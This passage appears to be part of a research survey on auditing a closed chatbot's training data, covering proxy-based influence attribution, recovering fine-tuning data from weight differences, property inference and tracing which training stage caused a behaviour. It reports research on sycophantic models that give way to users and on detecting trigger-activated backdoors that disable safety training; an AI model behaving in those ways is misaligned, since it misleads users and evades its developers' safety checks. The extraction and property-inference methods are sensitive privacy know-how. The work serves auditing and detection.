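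They used three small targets: ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs; a Music Transformer trained on 5,000 pieces of music; and GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia. They had 50 versions of each target, each retrained on a random half of the data. They trained the proxies on the target's own training set and computed the scores with TRAK. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is for proxies that they also trained to match the target's outputs (distillation).

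| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | GPT-2 with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Music Transformer (6 layers) | Same architecture | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
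| | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |

The scores are low even when the proxy has the target's exact architecture, partly because retraining on the same subset gives a somewhat different model each time, and no method can predict that variation. The fair comparison for a proxy is therefore the same-architecture score rather than 1. By that standard, DistilGPT2 did about as well as GPT-2 itself, while the smallest GPT-2 scored more than a third lower.

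Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that matching the architecture matters more than matching the size. ResNet-18 is almost the same size as the deeper ResNet-9 but scored far lower. The evidence for language models is thinner, because all three proxies for GPT-2 were versions of GPT-2. They also started from published pre-trained weights, so the experiment tested attribution only to fine-tuning data.

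Knowing the architecture family may not be enough either. The paper gives "ResNet" and "Transformer" as examples of families. ResNet-18 is a ResNet, but it scored less than half as much as TinyResNet, which has about 1/150 as many parameters. The nine-layer Music Transformer differed from its target only in having three more layers, but these reduced the score by more than a third.

### Why matching the outputs doesn't help much

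Distillation is the obvious way to use query access. The attributor trains the proxy partly on the data and partly to reproduce the probabilities that the target assigns to each possible output, which requires grey-box access. Distillation moved the proxies' outputs closer to the target's. But across the 15 proxies that Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested with and without it, distillation raised the LDS for eight, lowered it for six and never changed it by more than 0.03.

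Two models can give identical outputs and still learn differently from the same text. Suppose each text has two features, u and v. Model 1 has a separate weight for each feature and outputs w₁u + w₂v. Model 2 has a shared weight and outputs w(u + v). If every weight is 1, both models output u + v for any text, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by querying them.

Now take a question with u = 1 and v = 0, and two training texts on which the models make equal errors. Text A has u = 3 and v = 0, and text B has u = 0 and v = 4. Multiplying the gradients gives these scores:

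| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

In model 1, training on text B changes a weight that the question doesn't use. In model 2, the question and text B use the same weight, so B ranks first. Real architectures also differ in which computations share weights. Distillation matches only the outputs, so a distilled model may rank training texts differently from the original.

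### Scores from a model that never saw the data

For the fifth situation, Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed scores on the public GPT-2 without fine-tuning it on the Wikipedia passages. These scores had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model in the same comparison. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of passages with the highest scores, and the passages selected using either model were about equally useful.

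This is convenient for an attributor with little money, but it is also further evidence that a high score doesn't establish membership.

The LDS also evaluates predictions about a training recipe, averaged over many retrained models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that it can't evaluate an explanation of one particular trained model. An auditor is asking about one chatbot, which may have learned the old dose in a way that most retrained versions would not.

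### From small models to large ones

A proxy for a commercial model will almost always be much smaller than its target. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether a change of training data affects small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of different sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they calculated R², the share of the variation in the large models' loss that a straight line based on the small models' loss explains.

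Proxies with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation, had an R² of 0.97 or higher on four test sets, 0.89 on a fifth, and 0.65 on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage. (An appendix describes the same comparison with an 80-million-parameter proxy and a ratio of 85, so the exact gap is unclear.) R² was high even on some tests where the small models did no better than random guessing. With 370 times less computation, R² on SQuAD fell to 0.46, and the proxies also became less reliable on TriviaQA.

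These results concern whole datasets, but the auditor wants to rank individual documents. In image classification, small proxies did well at ranking too. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the target. For language models, Khaddaj and colleagues compared how models of different sizes ranked 80 million training examples, and the rankings from the 125-million-parameter and 760-million-parameter models had a correlation of only 0.16 for LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, and 0.054 for SQuAD.

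Some of that disagreement may be noise. Each ranking came from just three models trained on random subsets, and without a second set of models of the same size, we can't tell how closely two rankings would agree even if model size made no difference. Sindlinger and colleagues note that influence functions are sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Still, large models trained on data the small models selected did better than large models trained on random data. When someone selects millions of examples, many of the errors in individual scores average out. So for the chatbot, a small proxy is better for testing whether old leaflets as a group promote the wrong dose than for finding the leaflet responsible.

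Even comparisons between whole datasets can depend on how the proxy is trained. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets using small models, then compared the rankings with those from larger models whose training settings were tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and above 0.92 when they used a much lower one.

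The change in test loss after one training step shows why:

change in loss ≈ −η × (agreement between the gradients) + ½η² × (curvature term)

where η is the learning rate. When η is tiny, the first term dominates, and it tends to rank datasets in the same order at different model sizes. With larger steps, the curvature term can reverse the order. Wang and colleagues probably found weaker agreement than Khaddaj and colleagues at ordinary learning rates because some of their datasets were close variants of one another, for example the same web crawl with stricter removal of repeated text. Books and Wikipedia are easier to tell apart.

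### Proxies from another family

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to the chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on 5,900 examples of bad advice, such as bad career advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, and OLMo 3 7B did so about 45% of the time after training on the career advice. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores before training lowered this to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

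Filtering one model's data with scores from a model in another family worked to some extent, but never as well as using the first model's own scores. The models' scores broadly agreed on which examples were harmful but not on which were most influential. A separate classifier that rated only the harmfulness of each example also predicted part of the effect. Some of what carries over between models may therefore be a general judgement about the text, which an auditor could get without gradients.

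A model's own scores are not always a reliable standard. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used four open models to score fine-tuning examples for their effect on how often the model declines unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting answers in random ones. The scores identified examples that matter for the behaviour but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them.

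### Two substitutions at once

In all these attribution experiments, the researchers had the training data they wanted to score. Zhang, Deng and colleagues justify this partly by citing disclosure laws such as the EU's AI Act, but nobody can train a proxy model on the summaries the Act requires.

The auditor of a closed chatbot has to replace both the model and the corpus. The experiments with Llama 3 and OpenWebText replaced only the corpus, because the researchers had Llama's weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues, and Paulo and colleagues replaced only the model. None of these studies measured the error from replacing both.

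That error could be larger than the two separate results suggest. A proxy trained on a corpus with few old leaflets may have learned the current dose firmly. Its gradients for the old dose would then reflect how to overturn that knowledge, whereas the chatbot already gives the old dose. Researchers could measure the combined error on a small, fully open model by treating it as closed, computing scores with a different model trained on a different corpus, and then retraining the original without the top-ranked kinds of text.

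### When the architecture is undisclosed

For many commercial models, the auditor doesn't know the architecture in detail. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) lists the architectures of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as undisclosed. The auditor can reasonably assume that such a model is a transformer, since nearly all large language models are, but the results for ResNet-18 and the nine-layer Music Transformer suggest that knowing this may not be enough. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that current methods fail when the attributor can see only a model's outputs. The gap in size is also untested. Olmo 3's largest version is already about 40 times the size of the largest model in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues.

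An open model whose answers closely resemble the chatbot's may still be a poor stand-in for it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared eleven open and closed models, though it studied which parts of a prompt affect an answer, not which training data do. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the prompt mattered. Overall, the models' predictions matched much better than their sensitivity to the parts of the prompt. When both models answered correctly, their sensitivity matched better than their predictions, which suggests that some of the overall match in predictions came simply from giving the same answer.

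A better approach is to compute the ranking on several open models from different families and check how well each ranking predicts the others. If Llama, Qwen and OLMo models disagree about which texts promote the old dose, the auditor has no reason to expect any of them to match the chatbot. If they agree, the result is more credible, though open models may resemble one another more than they resemble the closed one. If the developer allows fine-tuning, the auditor can also run the fine-tuning check, with its control texts, on the closed model.

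## What do released weights reveal about fine-tuning data?

An auditor who has a chatbot's weights can often also get the weights of the model the developer started with. Suppose a supplier built the pharmacy's chatbot by fine-tuning an open model on its own customer conversations. The auditor can't read the conversations but can subtract the open model's weights from the chatbot's. This weight difference is the entire change that fine-tuning made to the model, and several methods try to infer the data from it.

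### Why the weight difference carries a trace

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so over the whole of fine-tuning

θ_f − θ₀ = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ_f for the final weights, η for the learning rate and g_t for the average gradient of the batch at step t. Apart from the factor −η, the weight difference is a sum of the fine-tuning examples' gradients. Most developers use more elaborate optimisers, such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight and so distort the sum.

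The difference between a model's base and fine-tuned weights is the sum of the updates made during fine-tuning. An auditor can't recover the individual updates from that sum without further information, but can test whether training on a given text would move the weights in the same direction. Unlike influence functions, this test doesn't require a particular answer to analyse, so the auditor can use it before anyone has noticed an error such as a wrong dose.

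### SELECT

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, by Morris, Yin and colleagues, applies this idea in a method called SELECT, which searches a public corpus for texts whose gradients add up to the weight difference. The auditor needs both sets of weights and some knowledge of the training procedure, including the optimiser.

1. The fine-tuned model labels the public texts. A news classifier, for instance, assigns each one a topic. Without a label there is no loss and therefore no gradient.
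2. A program creates artificial checkpoints on the straight line between the two sets of weights, because a text's gradient changes as training proceeds.
3. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient of every text for the model's last layer only, which saves memory and time.
4. It compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
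5. It picks texts one at a time, so that the running total of their gradients points along the weight difference.

Without the artificial checkpoints, the objective is to find the set B of, say, 1,000 texts that maximises

Σ −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B

where ℓ is the loss. A text scores highly if a training step on it would move the starting model towards the final one. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but gradient descent moves against the gradient.)

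Another problem is that the formula is a plain sum, so the best set is always the texts with the highest individual scores, and picking texts one at a time gives the same set. Morris and colleagues found that selecting by individual score did worse than random selection on all three classification tasks, probably because the top texts resemble one another. Their description of a total that points in the right direction makes more sense if the score depends only on the angle, not the length.

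Suppose the weight difference is (1, 1). A training step on leaflet A would move the weights by (3, 1), a step on the almost identical leaflet B would move them by (3, 0.9), and a step on a customer conversation, C, would move them by (0.5, 2.5).

| Selected texts | Total movement | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine of the angle to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (6, 1.9) | 7.9 | 0.89 |
| A and C | (3.5, 3.5) | 7.0 | 1.00 |

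The plain sum favours the two leaflets, while the angle favours the leaflet and the conversation, which together reproduce the direction exactly.

To test SELECT, the team trained a fresh copy of the starting model on 1,000 selected texts. They compared it with a copy trained on random texts and with the original fine-tuned model, which had trained on 10,000 examples. In the first three tasks, GPT-2 medium sorted texts into categories. The other tasks measured Llama 3.2's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on web documents from the MSMARCO collection.

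| Task | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative review), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO, Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO, Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The gain on AG News is striking because the selected texts were Wikipedia passages, not news. But the researchers chose the best version of each retrained model using a validation set, which an auditor would not have.

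The selected texts worked like the fine-tuning data but resembled it no more than random texts did. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between collections of text. On the web documents with the 3B model, the distance to the true data was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for the texts chosen by SELECT. They suggest that the public corpus was already very similar to the fine-tuning data, though the paper is inconsistent about which collection was which. In a separate check, replacing all the selected texts with true ones reduced the distance to 0.685, so the measure does respond when the right texts are present. The simplest explanation is that different datasets can change the weights in much the same way.

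Choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity takes little computation, and with the 1B model it gave almost the same result as SELECT (2.63 versus 2.61). SELECT was clearly better with the 3B model.

In another test, the team mixed the true fine-tuning data into the public corpus. SELECT's results improved as the share of true data rose from 10% to about 90%, and the researchers conclude that the method might be able to locate leaked training data. The test doesn't establish that, because a random selection would also contain more true data as the share rose. A better measure would be how many of the selected texts came from the true data.

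The choice of corpus matters more than the choice of optimiser. When the team selected texts for AG News from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, accuracy was only 36%. Using a different optimiser from the original developer's worsened perplexity somewhat at most, and SELECT still beat random selection in every combination.

### Naming the subject of fine-tuning

The subject of the fine-tuning data is easier to identify than the texts themselves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes how a model processes even unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random web texts through the starting model and the fine-tuned model and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all the texts.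 This average is a shift that the fine-tuned model applies regardless of the text.

They interpret this shift in two ways. First, they insert it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and see which tokens become probable. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Second, they add a multiple of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests. Asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about high-growth stocks.

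To measure how informative this is, they gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send a few prompts to both models, and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5 against the true answer. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on invented documents that state false facts, six on bad advice, six on a guessing game with a secret word, and one on number sequences that produce a preference for cats.

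| What the agent had | Broad subject right (grade 2 or more) | Much of the detail right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

To reach grade 2 on a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent needed only to name medicine or notice that the advice was bad. An auditor using the method might therefore learn that the supplier had trained the chatbot on painkiller leaflets, but would be much less likely to learn the dose in them.

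The trace seems to come from overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its loss by always leaning towards that theme. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift from the activations, the fine-tuned models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

Mixing in ordinary text removes most of the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of general web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the smallest Llama model, the trace disappeared with only 4,000 added texts, though the model also absorbed less of the false fact. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The researchers therefore present their high success rate partly as a warning that models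 built for research are unrealistically easy to audit. A chatbot that a supplier had trained only on pharmacy conversations might be almost as easy to audit, but a general assistant with a few hundred leaflets in its fine-tuning data would not be.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovers more from diluted data by comparing the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each position in a set of general web texts, the method finds the tokens whose logits rose most from the starting model to the fine-tuned one. It then lists the tokens that appear most often among these largest increases. A token's logit can rise consistently while the token remains far too improbable for the model to output, so this comparison detects changes that don't appear in the model's answers.

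On the false-fact models, the method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. The agent's descriptions improved too. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. A variant that groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts could also separate subjects. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, one group contained cooking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the invented documents. An auditor might recognise a leaflet's layout in the same way. Since the method uses only output scores, it would also work through an API that returned the score of every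 token for both models.

Other follow-ups try to make the differences easier to interpret. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a pair of networks that learn to describe activations in words and rebuild them from the description. When the researchers fed in activation differences, the descriptions contained the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate anything. On models trained on bad advice, the method beat a black-box baseline but not the best existing methods. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents an add-on that trains a fine-tuned model to describe its own weight difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts activation differences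 to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour.

### Reading the weights directly

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference itself. A layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, so fine-tuning changes its output by ΔW·a, where ΔW is that layer's part of the weight difference. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of simple terms, ordered by size:

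ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along one direction, v, and changes the output along another, u, by an amount proportional to σ. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest terms from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and look for any whose activations align unusually strongly or weakly with one of the u directions.

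Zhong and Raghunathan first tested this on models with backdoors that disable safety training when a prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1% on ordinary conversations. In the ninth it flagged 67%, although the paper's summary gives 93% as the minimum. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, and got a much better result with different ones. An auditor still needs an input that activates the behaviour. If none of the conversations mentions the painkiller, the method cannot find a direction for the wrong dose.

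They also ran a million conversations through three public assistants and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji the most, in half of its replies. But OLMo used them in 26% of its replies and Llama in only 6%, even though Llama had more emoji directions.

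OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so the researchers could compare the directions with a sample of 3,000 examples. They classified examples from both the supervised fine-tuning and preference data.

| Subject | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Chinese ideological content | 0.10–0.13% | 0 |
| Politics in general | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
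| Maths | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |

The number of directions is a poor guide to the composition of the data. Midjourney prompts and Chinese ideological content were equally rare (an estimated 0.10%, based on about three examples), yet only one of them produced any directions. Politics was far more common than either and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan respond that training on a subject may not change behaviour much, and they recommend checking findings against the model's behaviour. That is a fair answer for someone studying what the model does. An auditor who wants to know what the data contained can treat a direction as a lead, but the absence of a direction doesn't show that a subject was missing.

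### Estimating shares in the data

Some composition claims are about proportions, such as the share of patients in a medical dataset who were women. Inferring such proportions from a model is called property inference. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors.

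Their simpler method requires only black-box access. The auditor gives the model three openings, such as a patient greeting a doctor, samples 2,000 continuations of each, and has another model label the patient's sex where the text reveals it. The estimate is the share of women among the labelled patients. Sampling can also recover individual post-training examples, but Huang and colleagues warn that extracted examples are usually unrepresentative, so counting them would give a biased estimate.

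For the second method, the auditor needs the starting model, the training procedure, the size of the dataset and a similar collection of conversations. The auditor trains several dozen models on data with known shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and records how often each model uses telltale words such as "his" or "ovaries". The auditor then fits a statistical model that predicts the share from these word frequencies, and applies it to the outputs of the model under audit.

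The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for Llama 3 at three true shares of women.

| What the model trained to predict | Method | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Sampling | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The whole conversation | Word frequencies | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| The doctor's answers only | Sampling | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| The doctor's answers only | Word frequencies | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

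Sampling was very accurate when the model had trained on the whole conversation. When the model had trained only to predict the doctor's answers, sampling was slightly worse on average than always guessing 50%. Clues to a patient's sex are mostly in the patient's own messages, which such a model never learned to produce, so the patients it invents largely reflect its pre-training. Diagnoses also appear in the doctor's answers, and sampling estimated the shares of mental and digestive disorders to within two points in both kinds of Llama 3 model. It did badly on childbirth, a subject Llama 3 had hardly ever generated conversations about before fine-tuning, with errors of 4.6 and 7.7 points on a true share of 10.6%.

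An auditor could estimate the age of the supplier's conversations by sampling a few thousand customer enquiries from the chatbot and counting those that mention products withdrawn at about the same time as the old dose. The auditor should repeat this with the starting model as a control. A clear excess in the chatbot's enquiries would suggest old fine-tuning data. But many suppliers train only on the answers, in which case finding no excess would mean little.

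### When these methods stop working

The comparisons between two models need a known checkpoint from before fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the earlier ones, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. The checkpoint doesn't always have to be the exact starting point. Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned assistants with the base models from before chat training, and the agent's grades did not change significantly. In those assistants the narrow training came last, and its trace stood out from the changes made by chat training.

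Fine-tuning also has to be short. SELECT relies on gradients along the straight line between the starting and final weights, and it was tested on models fine-tuned for only three passes over 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens. In a longer run, the weights may move far from that line, making its gradients a poor guide to the actual training steps.

Merging, in which developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned models, should also cause trouble. If fine-tuning moved two weights by (2, 0) in one model and by (0, 2) in another, their average differs from the starting point by (1, 1). SELECT would then search for texts that push the weights along (1, 1), even if neither dataset contained any. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these experiments measured how serious the effect is.

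After reinforcement learning, part of the weight difference may not correspond to any document. Behaviours learned this way can still be detectable. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged more than 99% of responses from backdoors that other researchers had planted during reinforcement learning. However, long reinforcement learning after fine-tuning could obscure or alter the trace that fine-tuning left.

The nearest evidence comes from *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), which took models fine-tuned on whole medical conversations and trained them further to generate equal numbers of male and female patients. The average error of the sampling method rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 after preference tuning and to 13.6 after reinforcement learning. Always guessing 50% would give an error of about 13 points. The models' scores on medical questions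 hardly changed, and the preference tuning needed at most 500 pairs of answers. The defence was weaker against prompts not used in its training, with an error of 11.7 points after preference tuning and 7.6 after reinforcement learning.

This training was designed to hide the share, so ordinary reinforcement learning may obscure it less. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the same technique to conceal demographic bias in its data. An auditor who suspects this should ask for the checkpoint from before the extra training.

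## Can behaviour show which stage of training produced it?

To repair the pharmacy's chatbot, the developer has to know where the old dose came in: the pre-training data, the example answers in fine-tuning, or a scoring rule in reinforcement learning. An auditor without the training records has to infer the stage from the model's behaviour. The table lists the usual clues. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before every conversation.)

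| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model already gives the old dose | Pre-training | Assistant-style examples that the developer mixed into the data before post-training |
| The old dose appears only in the chat format | Post-training | A hidden system prompt, or a format that brings out something the model learned earlier |
| The chatbot knows of events after the base model's cut-off date | A later stage | Retrieval, a system prompt, or an inaccurate published date |
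| The chatbot recites a document that no public source contains | The developer's own data, probably added late | An internal document in the pre-training data, or text learned from another company's model |
| Without a question to answer, the model sets itself exercises and solves them | Reinforcement learning | Exercises in the pre-training or fine-tuning data |

Dates can show that a chatbot learned something after pretraining, but not that it learned something during pretraining. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the knowledge cut-off for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025. If that date is right, and a chatbot built on gpt-oss quotes a leaflet from 2025 without looking it up, a later stage of training must have supplied the leaflet. The old dose could have come from any stage, because it is older than all of them. For example, the supplier could have fine-tuned the chatbot last month on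 customer conversations from ten years ago.

### Does the base model do it too?

A base model continues text, so the auditor must write the question as a transcript with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, then measure the probability that the assistant's line states the old dose. If the base model gives the dose as often as the chatbot does, the training before post-training was enough to produce the error. If only the chatbot gives it, post-training either taught the dose or made the model state what it had already learned. The auditor should also ask the base model some easy questions in the same layout, since a model that can't follow the layout will fail even if it knows the answers.

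Comparing consecutive checkpoints works well for simple habits. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B before and after preference tuning. After tuning, the model's replies to short greetings such as "Hello" averaged about 34 tokens, up from about 20. It also used bold type about six times as often. Only preference tuning separates the two checkpoints, so it must have caused the changes.

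Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence, is harder to place. People usually blame post-training, because it rewards agreeable answers. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They showed each checkpoint a short moral scenario, inserted a verdict as if the assistant had already given it, and added a reply from the user. Their measure of capitulation is

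capitulation = P(the verdict changes after the user disagrees) − P(it changes after a neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because models often abandon an inserted verdict even after a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pre-training stage, the average probability of such a change was 46%.

In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first public checkpoint onwards. Apertus 8B better fits the usual view that capitulation comes from post-training, with a rise from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 lineages, the median change between the base model and the final model was only 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others. So in most of them, post-training adjusted an existing tendency.

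Assistant-style data in pre-training is the obvious candidate for the cause of OLMo 3's capitulation before fine-tuning, but such data doesn't always have this effect. Apertus was also pre-trained on some instruction-style sources, and its capitulation stayed low until fine-tuning.

The answer changes if we ask which scenarios a model gives way on. Huang and Cai recorded this for 240 scenarios and tested how well each earlier checkpoint predicts the final model's pattern, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing. In the three lineages above, pre-training checkpoints never scored more than 0.15. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning scored 0.53 and the one after preference tuning scored 0.92.

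Both findings can be true of the same model. It may have given way to users before post-training, and post-training may then have determined the situations in which it does so. The wrong dose is closer to a single scenario than to a general tendency, so even if the base model gives outdated doses for many drugs, the auditor still doesn't know that this one came from the base model.

An auditor without the chatbot's earlier checkpoints might instead use another assistant built on the same base model. For Tülu 3 8B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, one such assistant removed only 19% of the remaining prediction error, while Tülu's own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85%. The base model was more useful when developers had skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning to it directly, scoring between 0.33 and 0.94 on five OLMo 3 models trained this way.

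Checkpoints from the middle of a training run are harder to interpret. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models that had completed training on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse, even after the same fine-tuning. If a behaviour is missing from a checkpoint but present in the finished base model, the cause may therefore be the end of the training schedule rather than any new data.

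Open checkpoints may also lack the behaviour that an auditor wants to trace. *Not X, but When* (2026) looked for the origin of a Mandarin writing habit, a contrast of the form "not X, but Y". Models available through APIs used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, and human writers used it 0.94 times. Of twelve open checkpoints from five families, ten used it less than 0.5 times. Because these ten hardly have the habit, they can't show where the API models picked it up.

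### Sampling from the chat format

A chat template wraps each message in special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. Developers normally introduce these markers only in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model given only the opening marker should continue with text like the post-training prompts that followed it in training.

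Researchers tested this on OLMo 2 13B, whose public supervised fine-tuning data contain about 939,000 examples. They prompted the model a million times with only the start of the template, let it write freely, and searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each output.

The count of matches depends on the measure. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, and the string similarity is

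similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Barbero and colleagues compared string similarity with scores from an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists position by position and adding the results gives a score that is 1 for identical texts. They counted an output as memorised if its embedding score exceeded 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples. For string similarity, they used the customary threshold of 0.9.

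One output was a five-option multiple-choice question on the value of y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y. The closest training example has the same question and the same correct option, 5184, but the four wrong options and some of the wording around the solution differ. The pair's embedding score was 0.986 but its string similarity was only 0.699, so string matching would have missed it. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorised outputs by at least a factor of ten, assuming that every output with an embedding score above 0.95 is memorised.

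Barbero and colleagues could check those matches only because the fine-tuning data are public. When they sampled from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, they got plausible training examples, including a Python question and a worked maths problem that starts "Okay, so I need to figure out". Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's data, so these might be memorised prompts or new text in the same style. The method also needs control over the template, which closed models apply automatically, so they limit their claims to open models, though they think a user might be able to imitate the markers on a closed one.

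### Memory or shared topic?

A high embedding score could mean that the model has memorised an example, or only that its output is on the same topic. The pairs that Barbero and colleagues print give some idea of what each score means.

| Score | Model's output | Closest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of saris listed at Rs. 400 after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question, with the same odd grammar |
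| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
| 0.95 | Five equations, with phrases such as "Solve this plz." | Different equations, with the same phrases |
| 0.94 | Friends share a pizza with 16 slices | Friends share a pizza with 24 slices |
| 0.90 | Renting a car at $40 a day, plus a charge per mile | Renting a car at $40 a day, plus insurance |
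| 0.85 | Days until the deadline of a professor's project | Hours a professor needs to mark projects |
| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" |
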